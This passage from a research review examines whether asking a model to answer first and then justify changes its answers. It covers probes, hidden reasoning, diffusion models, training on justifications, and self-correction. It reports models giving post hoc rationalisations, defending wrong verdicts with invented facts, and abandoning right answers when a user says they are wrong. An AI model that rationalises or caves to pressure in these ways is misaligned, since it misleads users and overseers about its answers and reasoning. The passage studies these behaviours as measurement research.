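On GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of GPQA, all three methods started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the probe's and the reader's rates of improvement, where 0 means that they improved at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. GPT-OSS showed a weaker contrast between the two benchmarks, with differences of 0.435 and 0.227.

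Some of the reasoning on easy questions still affected the answer. DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or expressed a sudden insight about half as often per step in replies where the probe was confident throughout as in other replies. On a question about Python 3, the model first leaned towards an answer that would be right in Python 2, and the probe's confidence in it climbed to 90%. At step 38, the model's reasoning identified the difference between the versions, and the model switched answers. Stopping at the earlier confident reading would have produced the wrong answer.

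A probe can also appear to detect a model's decision when it is only detecting a word the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this on puzzles with several candidate answers. They read the activations of Qwen3.5-4B just before its reasoning first named a wrong candidate. A probe trained to identify the next candidate mentioned was right 96.6% of the time, while one trained to identify the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, close to the chance rate of 18.6%.

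This objection probably doesn't weaken the MMLU results much. When Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B with thinking turned on, the final answer was easier to read than the next candidate. The objection also matters less for the small-model probes, which were applied before the first word of the reasoning, when the model is normally about to discuss the facts of the question. But it is a good reason to distrust any single reading from the middle of a chain of thought.

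### Same answer, two routes

If a model gives the same answer with and without reasoning, it did not need the reasoning to reach that answer. Researchers often infer that the reasoning was a post hoc rationalisation, but this does not follow, because the model may still have used it.

A model may be able to reach the same answer in two ways, such as adding 3 and 6 directly or writing out the sum and reading off the result. If the answer stays the same when the written sum is removed, the model can reach it without the sum, but it may still have used the sum when it was there. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, suggest that capable models may hold the information from the written steps in their weights and use it even when they do not write the steps out.

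Reasoning can also check an early guess. Even when a model considers the alternatives and keeps its first answer, the check might have caught a mistake. Lewis-Lim and colleagues saw signs of this in QwQ-32B, whose confidence changed during the reasoning even when its answer stayed the same.

High accuracy is a further problem because it limits how many answers can change. On ARC-Easy, the model that Lanham and colleagues tested was right 96% of the time under both protocols. The upper limit on the flip rate given earlier means that at most 8% of its answers could differ, whatever role the reasoning played. A high rate of identical answers on an easy test is therefore mostly a result of the test's easiness.

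Weak models can also produce matching answers because they favour a particular letter. Bentham and colleagues found that some small models kept choosing the same letter even after the options were shuffled. Correcting for this bias removed most of the apparent rationalisation in those models. Differences in accuracy accounted for 74% of the variation in the corrected score, which suggests that the score largely measures whether a model can do the task.

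Reasoning can raise a model's confidence in an answer from 60% to 99% without changing the answer, so comparing probabilities can detect effects that comparing answers misses. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* compares the probability of the model's answer after its own reasoning with the probability after an instruction not to think. A second test replaces the model's reasoning with reasoning of the same length about an unrelated task, which looks more like normal text than a row of dots does.

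Even so, tests of this general kind are weak at detecting unfaithful reasoning. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) compared automatic measures with people's verdicts on whether chains were faithful. The measures reached AUCs of 0.63 to 0.67 on correct answers, but none was detectably better than chance on wrong answers, which is where 69% of the chains that people marked as unfaithful led. A model judge that read the reasoning did better, with AUCs of 0.830 on correct answers and 0.679 on wrong ones.

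The best evidence for rationalisation would be that the model keeps its answer no matter which answer the reasoning supports. Inserting a wrong chain of thought is a closer test of this than removing the chain, and in that test models change many of their early answers.

### What to expect from the two orders

When a model already strongly favours an answer before it writes any reasoning, answer-then-justify and chain-of-thought prompting should mostly produce the same answer. Reasoning first changes the answer only if the model writes reasoning that supports a different one and then gives that answer.

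Reasoning written first should change the answer mostly on questions where the model was unsure from the start. To illustrate with invented numbers, if 5% of chains contradict a strong early leaning and the model follows 45% of those, about 2% of answers change. If 30% of chains contradict a weak leaning and the model follows 70% of those, 21% change.

The available flip rates are consistent with this, although they compare reasoning first with a forced early answer, not with answering and then justifying. Lewis-Lim and colleagues used tasks on which reasoning first usually brings little benefit, such as common-sense questions. Reasoning changed 25% of the answers of instruction-tuned models, 24% of those of full reasoning models, and 65% of those of models trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. This last group also started out much less certain, so even on common-sense questions the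 order can matter a great deal for a model that has no firm answer until it has reasoned.

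## Hidden reasoning, non-sequential models and training on justifications

An answer that appears before its justification may still depend on reasoning, because some models produce hidden reasoning before they answer and others do not write from left to right. Training a model on justifications can also affect its later answers.

### Hidden reasoning before the answer

When a user tells a reasoning model to state its answer immediately and justify it, the model can work through the problem in its hidden reasoning, give the answer, and then write the justification. The user sees answer-then-justify, but the model has reasoned first, much as it would with chain-of-thought prompting. Write $h$ for the hidden reasoning, which may be empty. With $x$, $\delta$ and $y$ standing for the question, instruction and answer as before,

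$$p(y \mid x, \delta) = \sum_h p(h \mid x, \delta)\; p(y \mid x, \delta, h)$$

The visible justification does not appear in this formula, because the model writes it last. The instruction appears twice, so a request for a justification can affect the answer directly or by changing the hidden reasoning.

Sin and colleagues ran their main tests with hidden reasoning off, but they also tested their two prompts with it on. For these tests, they set the three commercial models to a low level of thinking. The table shows percentage accuracy on AMC 8, the easiest of their competition sets.

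| Model | Direct prompt, no thinking | Justification requested, no thinking | Direct prompt, low thinking | Justification requested, low thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.07 | 37.31 | 82.84 | 89.18 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 31.72 | 32.84 | 87.03 | 89.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.03 | 47.39 | 76.87 | 78.36 |

Turning on low thinking raised Haiku's accuracy under the direct prompt by 48 points. Requesting a justification raised it by 2 points without thinking and by 6 points with it. Accuracy was 35% with neither and 89% with both. Most of that difference comes from the hidden reasoning, but someone who saw only the visible replies could easily attribute it to the justification.

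With thinking on, the request improved accuracy in all 27 combinations of commercial model and benchmark. The average gain was 4.3 points, compared with 2.3 points for the same models with thinking off. The largest gain was Haiku's on the February HMMT problems, where accuracy rose from 28.6% to 44.5%. The wording alone does not easily explain a gain that large, since the same words added only 3.6 points on those problems when Haiku's thinking was off.

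### How a request can switch the reasoning off

The wording of a request can change how much a model reasons before it answers. "State the final answer immediately" is meant to control the visible reply, but it may also lead a model to skip that reasoning. Adding "and justify your answer" makes the request sound less like a demand for a quick guess.

This happened with Qwen3 8B, an open reasoning model. With thinking on, it got 23.5% of the AMC 8 problems right under the direct prompt and 91.8% when the prompt also asked for a justification. Sin and colleagues found that its thinking block was empty on 78% of the problems under the direct prompt. If it solved about 92% of the remaining 22%, it would get about 20% of all the problems right, so the empty blocks can account for nearly all of the 68-point gap.

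Under the direct prompt, the same model scored 95.0% on GSM8K and 76.0% on AMC 10, even though AMC 10 problems are harder than those on AMC 8. It evidently did a lot of reasoning on these two sets despite being told to answer immediately. An instruction can therefore turn off most of a model's reasoning on one benchmark and leave it largely intact on another.

The next table shows how much asking for a justification changed the accuracy of the seven open models with thinking on. It separates the five sets of competition problems (AMC and HMMT) from the other four benchmarks.

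| Model | Average change on competition problems (points) | Average change on other benchmarks (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | +3.2 | +1.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | +28.6 | +0.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | −0.4 | +1.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | +9.4 | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | +25.8 | +1.5 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | +22.8 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | −6.4 | +0.6 |

Outside competition mathematics, the gains with thinking are about as small as those without it. The very large gains on competition problems probably come more from how much the models reasoned than from the justification. Sin and colleagues report that the direct prompt led Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B to skip thinking on some of these problems. Qwen3.5 4B and 9B show the same pattern of scores, but there are no figures on how often their thinking blocks were empty.

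Qwen3.5 27B did worse on all five competition sets when asked for a justification, and its accuracy on the November HMMT problems fell from 54.2% to 42.0%. Sin and colleagues suggest that its hidden planning was already as good as it could be and that the demand for extra output disrupted it. That doesn't explain why it scored only 25.7% on the February problems, where the much smaller Qwen3.5 4B scored 48.1% with the same prompt. Another possible cause is the limit of 16,384 tokens per reply. If the request led the larger model to think longer, more of its replies may have been cut off before giving an answer.

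Hidden reasoning can also make the visible order less important. In *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, Devasier (2026) had models check factual claims against supplied evidence and give a verdict and a justification in either order. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B was right 89.5% of the time when the verdict came first and 88.0% when the justification came first. Llama 3.1 8B, which has no hidden reasoning, scored 69.7% and 72.5% respectively. Each figure comes from a single run, so neither gap is strong evidence, but Qwen's gap is what one would expect if it had reached its verdict before starting the visible reply.

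### Models that fill in text in any order

A masked diffusion language model does not have to write an answer before the reasoning that stands below it. It produces a reply as follows:

1. It starts with the prompt, followed by a fixed number of blanks.
2. It predicts a token for every blank at once and gives each prediction a probability, its confidence.
3. It fills in the blank where its confidence is highest and leaves the others empty.
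4. It predicts the remaining blanks again, now taking the new token into account, and continues until no blanks remain.

Suppose the model has to complete a page that starts with "Answer:" and continues with "Reasoning:". For the cafeteria sum, it could fill in "23 − 20 = 3" first, then "3 + 6 = 9", and then put 9 after "Answer:". The reader would see an answer followed by a justification, although the model wrote the justification first and the justification determined the answer.

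In symbols, let $\pi_s$ be the position that the model fills at step $s$. The token it puts there comes from

$$t_{\pi_s} \sim p(\cdot \mid x, \delta, t_{\pi_1}, \dots, t_{\pi_{s-1}})$$

An ordinary language model always generates text in order, so $\pi_s = s$. In a diffusion model, the answer can depend on any text the model has already filled in, including text that comes after the answer.

Yu and colleagues tested whether this protects accuracy when a model has to give its answer first. They instructed models to begin with "Answer:" and a number, then explain under a "Reasoning:" heading. They compared three models with 7 or 8 billion weights: Qwen2.5, an ordinary left-to-right model; LLaDA, a diffusion model trained from scratch; and Dream, a diffusion model built from the weights of a left-to-right model.

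On GSM8K, Yu and colleagues report that answering first lowered accuracy by about 67% for Qwen, 46% for Dream and 4% for LLaDA, in relative terms. LLaDA scored about 55% in either order, while Qwen scored only about 23% when it had to answer first. Dream's result suggests that being a diffusion model is not enough to avoid the drop. Yu and colleagues think Dream kept some of the left-to-right tendency of the model it came from.

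They also built a test, ReasonOrderQA, with 1,000 problems. In each, the model must find a few numbers hidden in about 1,000 tokens of irrelevant text, in sentences such as "The secret key X is 42", and calculate the value of a formula that uses them. The table shows LLaDA's accuracy under different rules for filling its blanks, and Qwen's for comparison.

| Model and rule for choosing the next blank | Reasoning first (%) | Answer first (%) | Drop (points) |
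|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, largest lead over the second-best token | 74.7 | 60.0 | 14.7 |
| LLaDA, highest confidence (the default) | 69.0 | 57.3 | 11.7 |
| LLaDA, least uncertainty over all tokens | 60.4 | 54.5 | 5.9 |
| LLaDA, random | 60.1 | 51.1 | 9.0 |
| LLaDA, left to right | 64.0 | 47.2 | 16.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 91.8 | 29.4 | 62.4 |

LLaDA lost some accuracy under every rule when it had to answer first, but much less than Qwen did. Under the default rule, its accuracy fell by 11.7 points, or 17% in relative terms, slightly more than the 14% maximum given in the paper's abstract. Qwen was by far the most accurate model when it could reason first, so a diffusion model like LLaDA is the better choice only if the answer has to come first and the model can't reason beforehand.

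LLaDA's drop was modest even when it filled its blanks strictly from left to right and so had to complete the answer before the reasoning. At each step, it still predicted all the later blanks but did not yet fill them in. *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares such unwritten predictions to a hidden chain of thought. For example, a model filling one cell of a Sudoku grid can take into account plausible values for the other empty cells. These predictions may explain why LLaDA's drop was smaller than Qwen's, although the two models were also trained differently.

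### When the order on the page stops mattering

Yu and colleagues explain LLaDA's results by its confidence in different tokens. A model usually has lower confidence in a hard answer than in the easy steps that lead to it, so a rule that fills in the highest-confidence tokens first tends to leave the answer until late. They recorded which of the 256 steps completed LLaDA's answer, and when its predictions for the unfinished reply first included nearly all of the hidden numbers.

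| Formula | Answer complete (step) | Hidden numbers found (step) | Accuracy, answer first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X + Y + Z | 10 | 87 | over 95 |
| X + Y − Z | 13 | 49 | about 55 |
| (X + Y) × Z | 63 | 63 | about 35 |
| (X − Y × Z) × W | 203 | 20 | about 1 |

LLaDA filled in harder answers later. With left-to-right filling, the answer was complete by step 10 to 13 for every formula, so the delay comes from the confidence rule, not from the answer's position.

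LLaDA did not always leave the answer until last, though. For simple addition, it completed the answer long before it had listed the numbers. It was in effect answering directly, but it was still nearly always right because the problem was easy, so the order did not matter. For X + Y − Z, it also answered early but was wrong almost half the time, and later steps brought little improvement. Yu and colleagues conclude that the method fails when the answer seems about as easy as the steps leading to it, because the model then does not delay the answer.

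Only (X + Y) × Z showed the benefit being tested for. LLaDA's predicted answers kept improving after it had found the numbers, from about 25% correct at step 20 to about 35% at the end. Even there, the correct answers were complete by about step 30 on average, earlier than the overall average of step 63. A long delay may therefore be a sign of difficulty rather than a cause of success. The last formula was too hard for LLaDA, which solved one of 109 problems.

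The length of the reply also matters. With 64 blanks instead of 256, LLaDA found the hidden numbers within 4 to 11 steps for every formula, and its accuracy improved more after it had found them. With more blanks to predict at once, it was worse at telling easy tokens from hard ones. This is a limitation because problems that need the most reasoning also need the longest replies.

### Fact-checking with a diffusion model

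Reasoning first can also make a diffusion model less accurate. Devasier gave LLaDA real-world claims with evidence and asked for a true-or-false verdict and a short justification. Accuracy was 86.2% when the prompt asked for the verdict first and 89.0% when it asked for the justification first. With both prompts, LLaDA settled the verdict within the first few steps and then filled in the justification around it.

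Devasier then stopped LLaDA from filling in the verdict until it had completed a set share of the other tokens.

| Share of other tokens completed before the verdict (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 86.2 |
| 25 | 86.6 |
| 50 | 79.2 |
| 75 | 73.8 |
| 90 | 71.9 |

The first quarter made no difference, probably because it was mostly the brackets and labels that the output format required. After that, accuracy fell steadily. LLaDA often predicted the right verdict early and then reversed it as mistakes accumulated in the justification.

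Two further tests support this explanation. In the first, Devasier fixed the verdict to the wrong value and had LLaDA fill in the justification. In 44% of cases, the justification supported the right verdict instead. In most of the rest, LLaDA defended the wrong verdict with faulty logic (37% of all cases) or invented facts (13%). In the second test, Devasier gave LLaDA these flawed justifications, hid words such as "true" and "supported", and had it fill in only the verdict. Accuracy fell to 57.3%, compared with 97.1% when human fact-checkers had written the justifications. LLaDA can thus settle on a verdict before it has any justification, but a flawed justification can still lead it to the wrong verdict.

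The justification was limited to about 48 tokens, which left little room for careful reasoning. Devasier kept it short because longer justifications tended to state the verdict outright. The evidence was also in the prompt, so there was not much to work out. Written steps are more useful in arithmetic, where the answer depends on them, and this probably explains most of the difference from the results of Yu and colleagues. For either task, readers cannot tell from the layout of a diffusion model's reply whether the model produced the answer before the reasoning.

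### Training on justifications

A justification in a chat does not affect the answer above it, but it can affect answers in future chats if the developer uses it for training. *SCOTT* (2023), a method for training small models to reason, put the reasons before the answer because reasons generated afterwards do "not affect the decision making by design". This is true when a trained model answers, but training a model to write justifications changes the weights it also uses to compute answers.

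Sin and colleagues isolated this effect by training models only on the justifications. In ordinary training on text, the loss measures how improbable the model finds each token of the text, and the training adjusts the weights to reduce it. Sin and colleagues left the answer out of the loss. For a question $x$, its correct answer $y$, and a justification with tokens $c_1, \dots, c_T$, the loss is

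$$-\log p(c_1 \mid x, y) - \log p(c_2 \mid x, y, c_1) - \dots - \log p(c_T \mid x, y, c_1, \dots, c_{T-1})$$

The model receives the correct answer, but the sum has no term for predicting it, so training does not directly raise that answer's probability.

Training a model on justifications can still affect its answers indirectly. To predict a justification, the model uses what it computed while reading the question, so training encourages it to extract information from the question that is useful for justifying an answer. When the model later reads a new question, the same kind of information is available for answering it.

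The training set consisted of 3,500 mathematics problems with whole-number answers. Each model received the correct answers, wrote its own justifications, and was then trained on them. In a comparison on Mistral-Small 24B, training on the model's own justifications worked better than training on a stronger model's, especially on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where accuracy was 45.2% with its own and 36.4% with the stronger model's.

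Sin and colleagues trained ten open models and tested each on nine benchmarks. The trained models beat direct answering in 91% of the 90 model-benchmark combinations and beat the untrained models' answers to the justification prompt in 73%. But the average improvement over that prompt was only about 0.8 points (1.0 on the six mathematics benchmarks and 0.4 on the other three). Without any training, the prompt had already improved the same models' scores by 2.1 points over direct answering.

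Even 0.8 points may be too high. For three of the models, Sin and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds and averaged the results on three benchmarks. The table compares these averages with the results from the prompt alone.

| Method | Average over three models and three benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|
| Justification prompt, no training | 38.3 |
| Training on the justification only | 38.4 |
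| Training on the answer and the justification | 36.5 |

Training on justifications alone hardly changed accuracy, and including the answers made it worse. Leaving the answer out of the loss was better in all nine comparisons, by 0.8 to 4.2 points, as Sin and colleagues emphasise, but in these tests the advantage came from avoiding the damage done by training on the answers rather than from learning to justify them. Training on the answers may do damage because a model that can't solve a competition problem in one step learns to guess when it has to produce the answer immediately.

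### Reasons after the label in small models

Training small models on rationales placed after the answer has brought larger gains. These experiments use distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from text written by a larger "teacher". In *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) trained three students with about 2 billion weights or fewer on three sets of multiple-choice questions about everyday life and basic science. The teacher, Mistral-7B, had written a rationale for each correct answer. The students learned to predict both the answer and the rationale, unlike in the masked training.

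The table gives the average accuracy over the three students and three sets.

| Training text for each question | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 64.9 |
| Rationale, then answer | 69.9 |
| Answer, then rationale | 73.2 |
| Shuffled rationale, then answer | 32.7 |
| Answer, then shuffled rationale | 72.0 |
| Answer, then the 15 most important words of the rationale | 74.2 |
| Answer, then 15 words similar in meaning to the answer | 64.8 |

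Every student did better on every set when trained with the rationale after the answer than with the rationale first or with none. A student trained this way can stop after the answer at test time, so it benefits from the rationales without writing any.

The students do not seem to have learned to reason from the rationales. Shuffling the words in the rationales lowered scores by only about one point when the rationales came after the answer. Training on selected words from each rationale worked at least as well as training on the whole text. Wadhwa and colleagues selected the words that most strongly influenced the answer of a model trained to give its rationale first. For example, one question asks whether a nerd or a bodybuilder is likely to pitch a baseball faster, and the rationale says that bodybuilders have more strength, which could help them throw faster. The selected words included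 "strength", "throw", "baseball" and "faster". Words that merely resembled the answer did not help, so the useful words must have carried information that connects the question to the answer.

Placing shuffled rationales before the answer in training greatly reduced accuracy. On the set with two options per question, it fell to between 21% and 45%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so the students must often have failed to produce a usable answer. A student trained this way has to write gibberish before every answer, whereas rationales placed after the answer affect it only through the weights.

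The advantage of putting the answer first is smaller on problems that need several steps. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling Reasoning Ability from Large Language Models with Adaptive Thinking*, trained two small models, GPT2-Large and T5-Large, on 12 tasks. On commonsense questions, GPT2-Large scored 52.7% after training on answers alone, 35.0% with the rationale first, and 56.4% with the answer first. On GSM8K, putting the rationale first was slightly better for both models, but both scored below 7% in either order.

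Chen and colleagues give two reasons why the answer-first order succeeds. Small models make many mistakes in their reasoning, and these can't affect an answer that comes before it. They also argue that a model which gets an answer wrong will write a strange rationale for it, which increases the loss and concentrates training on the hard questions. This second reason is doubtful, because in their loss function the rationale follows the correct answer from the training data rather than the model's own wrong answer.

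In their results, the apparent benefit of putting the answer first depends on the baseline. Compared with training on answers alone, adding rationales after the answers raised GPT2-Large's accuracy by an average of 1.8 points over the 12 tasks but lowered T5-Large's by 0.2. For T5-Large, the answer-first order looks much better than the rationale-first order mainly because putting the rationale first lowered accuracy so much.

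### Code, translation and vision

The same approach can help with longer outputs. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought in Code Generation*, trained models on programming problems with the explanation either before or after the code. Putting the code first improved performance by a relative 9.86%, and they found that the usual order, with the reasoning first, may bring no benefit. However, a model writing a program can use the early lines when it writes the later ones, so it may need a separate chain of thought less than it would when the answer is a single number.

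*Boosting LLM Translation Skills without General Ability Loss via Rationale Distillation* (2024) uses rationales to help a model keep its existing abilities while it learns to translate, rather than to improve the answers the rationales explain. A model trained only on translations can lose some of its other abilities, so the method has the model write its own rationales and adds them to the training text.

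Models that work with images have shown the opposite result. Sin and colleagues cite two studies from 2025, one on visual tasks and one on navigation by sight, in which models trained to answer first and explain afterwards did worse than models trained without any reasoning. Given these findings and the T5-Large results, it is unsafe to assume that training on justifications is harmless just because they come after the answer. A developer who wants better direct answers should compare the trained model both with one trained on answers alone and with the original model prompted to justify its answer.

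## Whether a model changes its mind while justifying

A model that answers first can contradict or withdraw its answer while giving reasons for it, which leaves two answers in the reply. Models rarely correct themselves like this when they are continuing their own text. They change many more answers when a user questions them, and often give up right answers as well as wrong ones.

Suppose pens come in packs of three for £2, and a user asks what 12 pens cost, telling the model to answer first and then justify the answer. An invented reply might read:

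> £6. Twelve pens make four packs of three. Each pack costs £2, so the total is 4 × £2 = £8.

The explanation reaches the right answer without mentioning that it conflicts with the first line. Should a grader count £6 or £8?

In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. The prompt included a long list of instructions, some of which encouraged the model to state its conclusion first. One reply began "Short answer: Walk." and then correctly explained that the car had to be at the car wash.

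Jo's software found this point in seven of 20 replies to one version of that prompt, but marked only two of those seven as right. The software looked for set phrases, so it may have misread some replies. With a short prompt that mainly told the model to reason in four steps, all 20 replies were right.

### Which answer to count

An evaluator who wants to know whether asking for a justification changes the answer should count the first answer, £6, because only that one is comparable with a direct answer. If the aim is to find out what answer a reader would take from the whole reply, the evaluator should count the last one the model supports, £8, though this gives answer-then-justify some of the advantage of chain-of-thought prompting.

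The safest method is to record both answers and decide, before seeing the results, which one counts. A reply that gives two answers without a final choice belongs in a separate category.

A model's final answer can be hard to identify. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) challenged models on their answers. Their software could find an answer in more than 95% of first replies but in only 82% of replies to the challenge, mostly because the models rambled without confirming or changing their answer. When the researchers asked for a final answer in a further message, they got usable results for 97% of conversations.

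Software can also pick out the wrong part of a reply. In pilot tests for *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026), it often picked options that the model had only mentioned. So Lee added "Final answer: (" to the end of each reply and checked which letter the model gave the highest probability.

Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, used software that counted an answer as right if it contained the right name, even if the model rejected that name. By this count, Mistral-7B corrected 72% of its errors in one test, but the figure was 55% when a model read the answers in full.

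An apology is also poor evidence that a model has changed its answer. When Lee challenged OLMo-2 7B, it opened 80% of its replies with a concession such as "You're right" but gave up only 19.7% of its correct answers.

### The pull of a visible answer

When a model justifies an answer, that answer is part of the text it is continuing. Reasons that follow an answer usually support it, so the model is more likely to defend what it said. But the steps it writes may lead to a different answer, as "4 × £2" leads to £8. In the Nobel Prize example from *Order Matters in Hallucination*, Claude mentioned Nigeria's laureate but still defended its answer that Nigeria had not won.

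Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, measured the first pressure by sometimes hiding a model's answer from it. Google's Gemma 3 12B chose between two possible latitudes for a city. In a second prompt, the researchers showed it either its answer or "xx", gave it advice supposedly from another model, and asked for a final choice. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it, or was blank.

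Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when that answer was shown. It never changed its answer when the first answer was shown and the advice was blank. When the advice disagreed with its first answer, Gemma switched in 85.0% of trials with that answer hidden and in 39.2% with it shown.

In an easier task, Gemma had to say which of two numbers was even, then choose again after seeing its answer, which the researchers sometimes replaced with the wrong one. It rejected the displayed answer 74.5% of the time when they had replaced it and 8.8% of the time when they had not, so it was not simply copying what it saw. Gemma wrote no reasons between its two choices, so these experiments measure how the displayed answer influences the second choice without any steps that might expose a mistake.

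*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that most models also correct an error less often when it is presented as their own output than when the same error is presented as someone else's. The study's measure of this gap, called the blind spot, was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reported that the blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models and that adding the word "Wait" reduced it by 89.3%. The models could therefore often correct the error but did not do so without a cue.

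### When further writing exposes an error

Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, tested how often models withdraw an answer without being challenged. They asked a question, such as one asking for a politician born in New York City, followed it with an answer the model had given earlier, and let the model continue. They used only wrong answers that the model could recognise as wrong. For example, a model might answer "Hillary Clinton" but give a different birthplace when asked separately where she was born.

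Three models with 7 or 8 billion weights withdrew between 11% and 26% of these wrong answers. On questions asking for the child of a given parent, they withdrew between 1.5% and 15%. The answers they withdrew were usually wrong (77% to 99%, depending on the model and the questions).

The rates are low partly because a model may stop before writing anything that could expose the error. Llama 3.1 8B stopped right after the answer in 74% of cases on the first set of questions. When Yang and Jia added the word "is" to make it continue, it withdrew 57% of its wrong answers instead of 26%. The same change made almost no difference on the questions about children. Continuing may have helped on only one set because a sentence about a politician easily leads to a birthplace.

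Yang and Jia also steered the models' activations at the last token of the answer towards those associated with wrong answers. The models then withdrew more than 70% of all answers, including right ones. So whether a model withdraws an answer depends partly on its internal state when it finishes the answer, before it writes any explanation.

Yang and Jia's experiment is the closest evidence on what happens during a justification, but they didn't ask the models for reasons. Searches have found no study that counts how often a model withdraws its answer when simply asked to explain it. The rate could be higher than in their experiment, because a justification requires the model to keep writing, or lower, because the request presents the answer as something to defend.

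Reasoning models recheck their answers more often, but this may not change the answers much. *First Try Matters* (2025) compared the first answer in eight such models' reasoning with their final answer, and found that final accuracy depended mainly on the first answer. The models also rechecked more on easy problems than on hard ones, where rechecking would be more useful.

### Asking the model to check

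Asking a model to check its answer differs from asking it for reasons because it raises the possibility of a mistake. In an influential early study, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review their answer, and answer again. The table shows accuracy in per cent. CommonSenseQA is a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

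| Model and task | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, GSM8K | 91.5 | 91.0 | 91.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, CommonSenseQA | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.5 |
| Llama 2 70B, GSM8K | 62.0 | 58.0 | 41.5 |
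| Llama 2 70B, CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | 24.0 | 43.0 |

The GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 results come from the prompt closest to a request for reasons: "Verify whether your answer is correct, and provide an explanation." After two reviews, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy was half a percentage point lower on each task, a net loss of one question out of 200. Llama 2's accuracy fell by about 20 points on each, so the harm from the same prompt can vary greatly between models.

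Earlier studies reported that self-correction raised accuracy, but they used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so a model could never change a right answer to a wrong one. Huang and colleagues found that self-correction with this stopping rule raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA from 75.8% to 89.7%. Even random guessing would raise accuracy somewhat under this rule, because the guesses would replace only wrong answers.

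Later results are more favourable to self-correction on some tasks. In *Illusions of reflection* (2025), every model did better on an open-ended task after reflecting on its first attempt, but 85% of reflection attempts repeated the original type of failure. Reasoning models gained 3.6 percentage points on average, compared with 11.1 for other models, so training a model to reason did not make it better at this kind of revision.

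### Challenges that imply an error

A challenge such as "I think that's wrong" gives the model no new facts about the question, but it reveals what the user thinks. A model that has learned to please users may change its answer for that reason alone.

Tran compared a challenge with a more neutral request, using Qwen2.5-7B and 200 trivia questions. When asked to answer again and to change its answer only if it was sure it was wrong, the model corrected no wrong answers and changed five right answers to wrong ones. When told "I think that's wrong", it corrected 12 wrong answers and changed 71 right answers to wrong ones, which lowered its accuracy from 59.5% to 30%.

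In 2023 experiments by Laban and colleagues, which covered ten models and seven tasks, challenging the models changed 46% of their answers and lowered accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points. How often answers changed depended heavily on the wording of the challenge. "Are you sure?" changed 27% of answers, while "I don't think so, are you sure?" changed 57%.

More recent models differ widely. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, asked four models 200 mathematics and reasoning questions and tried two challenges on each answer. The table shows how many answers changed.

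| Model | "Are you sure?": wrong to right | "Are you sure?": right to wrong | "You are wrong!": wrong to right | "You are wrong!": right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10 | 9 | 11 | 93 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7 | 2 | 11 | 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 | 72 | 11 | 30 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 12 | 6 | 18 | 14 |

Claude's answers were stable when it was asked whether it was sure, but it abandoned 93 of its 131 right answers when told it was wrong. GPT-5.2 was more easily swayed by the milder question. The number of corrections varied much less, from 6 to 18, so the models differed mainly in how many right answers they kept. The test was small and newer models have replaced these, so the figures are a poor guide to current models.

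Two small tests with medical exam questions also gave opposite results. In *ChatGPT's Performance on Portuguese Medical Examination Questions*, asking GPT-3.5 Turbo "Are you sure?" led it to correct 12 wrong answers and change 24 right answers to wrong ones. In *Performance of 5 AI Models on United States Medical Licensing Examination*, most changes were corrections, and Grok never changed an answer.

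A user may also argue for a different answer. *Who Flips?* (2026) found that the share of answers that changed in response differed by 80 percentage points between models, but by at most 10.5 points between short and long arguments.

If the evaluator keeps challenging the model, the result also depends on when the evaluator stops. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) found that reasoning models that abandoned a right answer most often returned to it after several more rounds. An evaluator who stopped after the first challenge would count these answers as wrong.

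### When changing answers raises accuracy

Wrong answers are usually less stable than right ones. In *TRUTH DECAY* (2025), up to 50% of wrong first answers changed over several turns, compared with about 10% of right ones. Accuracy can still fall, because a model that starts with mostly right answers has more right answers to change, and it may replace a wrong answer with another wrong one.

Lee expresses this as a break-even rule. Let $a$ be the accuracy of the first answers, $r$ the share of wrong answers that the model corrects, and $b$ the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

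$$\text{change in accuracy} = (1-a)\,r - a\,b$$

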